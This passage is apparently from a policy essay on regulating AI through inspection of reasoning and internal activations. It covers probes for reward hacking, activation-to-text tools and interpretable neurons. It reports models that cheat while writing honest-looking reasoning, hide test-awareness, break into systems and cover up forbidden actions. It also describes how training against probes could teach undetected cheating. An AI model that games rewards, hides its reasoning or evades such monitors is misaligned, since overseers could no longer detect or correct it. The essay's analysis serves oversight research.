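Even a strict ban would leave gaps, because other parts of training can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a KL penalty, a common training setting that discourages a model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With the penalty, models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Korbak and colleagues list other indirect routes. Training a model to make its final answers look good can also affect its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. If a developer uses a monitor to find and repair flawed training tasks, it may, over many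 runs, select for models whose cheating the monitor does not detect.

A ban could also be too broad. Korbak and colleagues think some kinds of training on the reasoning might make models substantially safer, and a developer might reasonably accept slightly less monitorable reasoning in return, in their view. A rule against any reward that depends on the reasoning might even forbid training a model to make its reasoning clearer.

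### Reading the activations

An inspection of internal activity would not depend on what the model chose to write. The simplest tool is a probe, a small detector that looks for a particular pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports on probes for reward hacking. To find the pattern, the researchers took the average activation for examples of cheating and subtracted the average for honest examples:

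*d* = mean(cheating) − mean(honest).

A probe can then score any new activation *a* by calculating *a* · *d*. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 2) for cheating and (1, 2) for honest work, so *d* is (4, 0). A new activation of (4, 7) scores 16 and one of (1, 7) scores 4, so a probe with a threshold of 10 would flag only the first. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the threshold works the same way. As with a face matcher, raising it reduces false alarms but misses more cheating, so a certificate would need to limit both kinds of error.

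Goodfire found that its probes caught cheating that monitors of written reasoning missed, including kinds unlike the examples used to build the probes. It found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, depending on the model and benchmark. These rates depend on a broad definition that includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. Because Goodfire sells interpretability tools, a regulator would want someone else to measure the probes' error rates.

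*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious tool, which uses two copies of a model to translate activations into sentences. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

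Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but the model did not say so. For an auditor, this is perhaps the best argument for internal inspection, since a count of the model's own remarks would have missed those cases. But the tool's training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or understandable, so a description could help the second copy and still contain a false detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods, and an inspector would need to do the same.

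On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained how its priorities had changed. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have become harder to monitor. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models broke into real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

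Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's activations into text. The monitors look for signs of misbehaviour that do not appear in the text a model writes. Anthropic doesn't treat them as a primary line of defence because they are not yet reliable enough. A law that required a model to pass such an inspection before release would rely on these tools more than their developers do.

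By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks in favour of more immediate problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Since two leading teams have decided that a full explanation of a frontier model is not a realistic goal for now, a regulator should not demand one from every developer.

### What readable neurons would change

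Other research from autumn 2026 reached more optimistic conclusions about individual neurons, the units in a network that each respond more or less strongly to a given input. Researchers had long believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. One famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts and studied that model instead of the neurons.

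*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these responses have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Many neurons that appeared to mix concepts had started with one concept and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

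The percentages depend on how many weak responses one counts and what one considers a single job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to sea voyages in general. Cammarata presents the figures as a rough guide and warns against relying on a single score for how understandable a network is, as a simple pass mark would.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron responded to prompts on two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the Bible, but it added the name John in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author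 of the fourth Gospel.

If these results hold for frontier models, an inspector could study the certified model directly, without having to trust that a second model described it accurately. Comparing a model before and after a change would also become easier. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Neurons were less useful for routine screening, where classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better.

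In the same study, Shone and Dunlap tested several "unlearning" methods, which developers can use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most appeared to hide knowledge useful for cyberattacks rather than remove it. A model treated this way could pass a safety test by doing badly on questions about cyberattacks, while someone could still recover the knowledge. An inspector who examined the model's neurons might notice that the knowledge was still there.

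Inspecting a model would still be a large task if its neurons were readable. Knowledge of a fact is usually spread over many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that few neurons matter at any one moment. In one model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised the loss by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone inspecting a large model would therefore probably need AI to do most of the reading, and would then have to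 check that AI as well.

### Whether to require any of this yet

Mechanism rules may reveal problems that tests miss. A model can appear safe while hiding knowledge, cheating silently or recognising a test without saying so. Henry argues that a model that behaves differently when watched defeats a test but does not obviously defeat a reading of its computation. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that current tools would work on an incident as complex as the attack on Hugging Face. Google DeepMind's team wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models carrying out long tasks.

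One reason to wait is that no agreed measure exists. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how monitorable a model must be for a given use. A monitor's accuracy isn't enough to go on, since the most serious risks may come from a model or a person trying to evade it. A regulator that required "faithful reasoning" today would have to choose between tests that measure different things, as Virginia did when it chose a measure that counted true positives and left out false positives.

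A pass mark would also encourage companies to game it. If release depended on a model's reasoning looking clean, the quickest way to pass would be to train it to look that way, and Google's accident shows where that can lead. Penalising a model whenever a probe fires could teach it to cheat without triggering the probe. A regulator could keep its own probes secret, as NIST does with its photographs, but it would need access to each model's activations. Companies may resist giving that access even more strongly than NEC resisted disclosing its training data in the Bridges case.

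Rules could also fix a design too early. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In October of that year, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. A law that named the original as the official inspection method would have been out of date within months. A law that required readable reasoning might discourage a new design that was safer in other ways. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn against firm commitments to preserve written reasoning in its present form.

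These objections are strong against a pass mark but much weaker against a duty to collect evidence. A regulator could require developers to store reasoning securely, record the information their reward systems receive, and publish the results and methods of monitorability tests. None of this would require agreement on a passing score, and it would give regulators data for setting one later. Regulators could also treat a worrying result from an inspection of a model's internal activity as grounds for further investigation.

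Requiring developers to preserve any model involved in a serious incident would be simpler still. METR could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said its researchers could not run it either. Without the model, an auditor cannot repeat its actions under changed conditions or examine its activations as it works, even with better tools.
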